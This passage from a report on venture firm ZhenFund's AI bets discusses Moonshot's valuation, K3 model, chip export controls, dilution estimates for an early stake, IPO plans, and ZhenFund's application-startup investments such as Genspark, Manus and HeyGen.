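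It is much less clear whether these companies can earn back what they spend, so Zhu may still turn out to be right about the business even if he was wrong about the investment. Investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion, about 117 times its annual recurring revenue, compared with 15 times for Jasper in early 2023. Moonshot also lets anyone download K3 and run it on their own machines, so many users don't have to pay the company anything. Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) points out that companies releasing models this way were still losing money. Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they would earn by hosting K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

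K3 also bears on Mi Lei's warning that Chinese companies could not get far without advanced chips. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on Nvidia chips restricted by American export rules. Moonshot either got the chips despite the rules or trained K3 without them, so the rules did not stop a Chinese startup from coming close to the American leaders. They may still have limited its business, because demand for K3 strained the computing capacity Moonshot used to serve customers.

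### What an early stake might be worth

ZhenFund has not published the size of its stake in Moonshot, what it paid, or whether it has bought or sold shares since, so the following sums only illustrate what an investor in the first round could have made.

Moonshot's valuation rose about 67-fold, from $300 million in 2023 to $20 billion in May 2026. A fund that invested at the 2023 valuation and kept the same percentage of the company would have had about 67 times its money on paper. If new share issues had cut its percentage in half, it would have had about 33 times.

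A fund that bought no more shares probably kept less than half of its original percentage. If the $2.5 billion valuation of early 2024 included the $1 billion or so of new money, that round gave the new investors about 40% of the company and left earlier shareholders with 60% of their previous percentage. The $2 billion round at $20 billion cut that by another tenth, to 54%. Moonshot also sold shares in October 2023, in mid-2024 and several more times before May 2026. If dilution had left the fund with a third of its original percentage, the multiple would be about 22. ZhenFund could have protected its percentage by investing again, but it would have paid much more for those shares and earned less on them.

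How much ZhenFund gained depends on the size of its investment as well as the multiple. A $1 million investment that grew 33 times would be worth $33 million, less than half the value of ZhenFund's shares in DeepGlint when that company listed.

These gains remain on paper until someone buys the shares. By early September 2026 Moonshot had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, where it hoped to raise $3 billion. It first had to dismantle its overseas holding company to satisfy Chinese regulators, as Osawa explains in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. On 10 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that the company was also considering Shanghai, partly because it needed cash and partly because many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. Early shareholders usually have to hold their shares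 for some months after a listing, and Dai knows from Jumei how far a share price can fall once trading begins.

### Application startups

ZhenFund's website lists the partner who led each application investment but not the date, so it is hard to tell which, if any, the firm made in 2023. Some may be older than ChatGPT, and others clearly came later.

Dai's own list includes the AI application Genspark, which launched in 2024 as a search engine and later turned to agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for a user. The choice is slightly surprising, since Dai had thought it too early for AI to overturn search. But he had based that view on what ChatGPT could do in February 2023, and models had improved a great deal by the time Genspark launched.

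Yuan Liu, ZhenFund's other managing partner, made the first investment in Manus, which became known in 2025 for its agent. Manus's chief scientist is Ji Yichao, the founder of Magi. Emma Yin, a partner, invested early in HeyGen, which generates videos with artificial presenters, and Opus Clip, which cuts long videos into short ones. Both products fit Dai's argument about technology that is useful at 80 points, because customers can watch a video before publishing it.

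Dai's list also includes YouWare and the software vLLM, which makes large models cheaper to run, as well as a rocket company, a video game and a fragrance brand. His colleague Fangzhou Yao backed MetaX, a Chinese company that designs the type of chip used to train large models.
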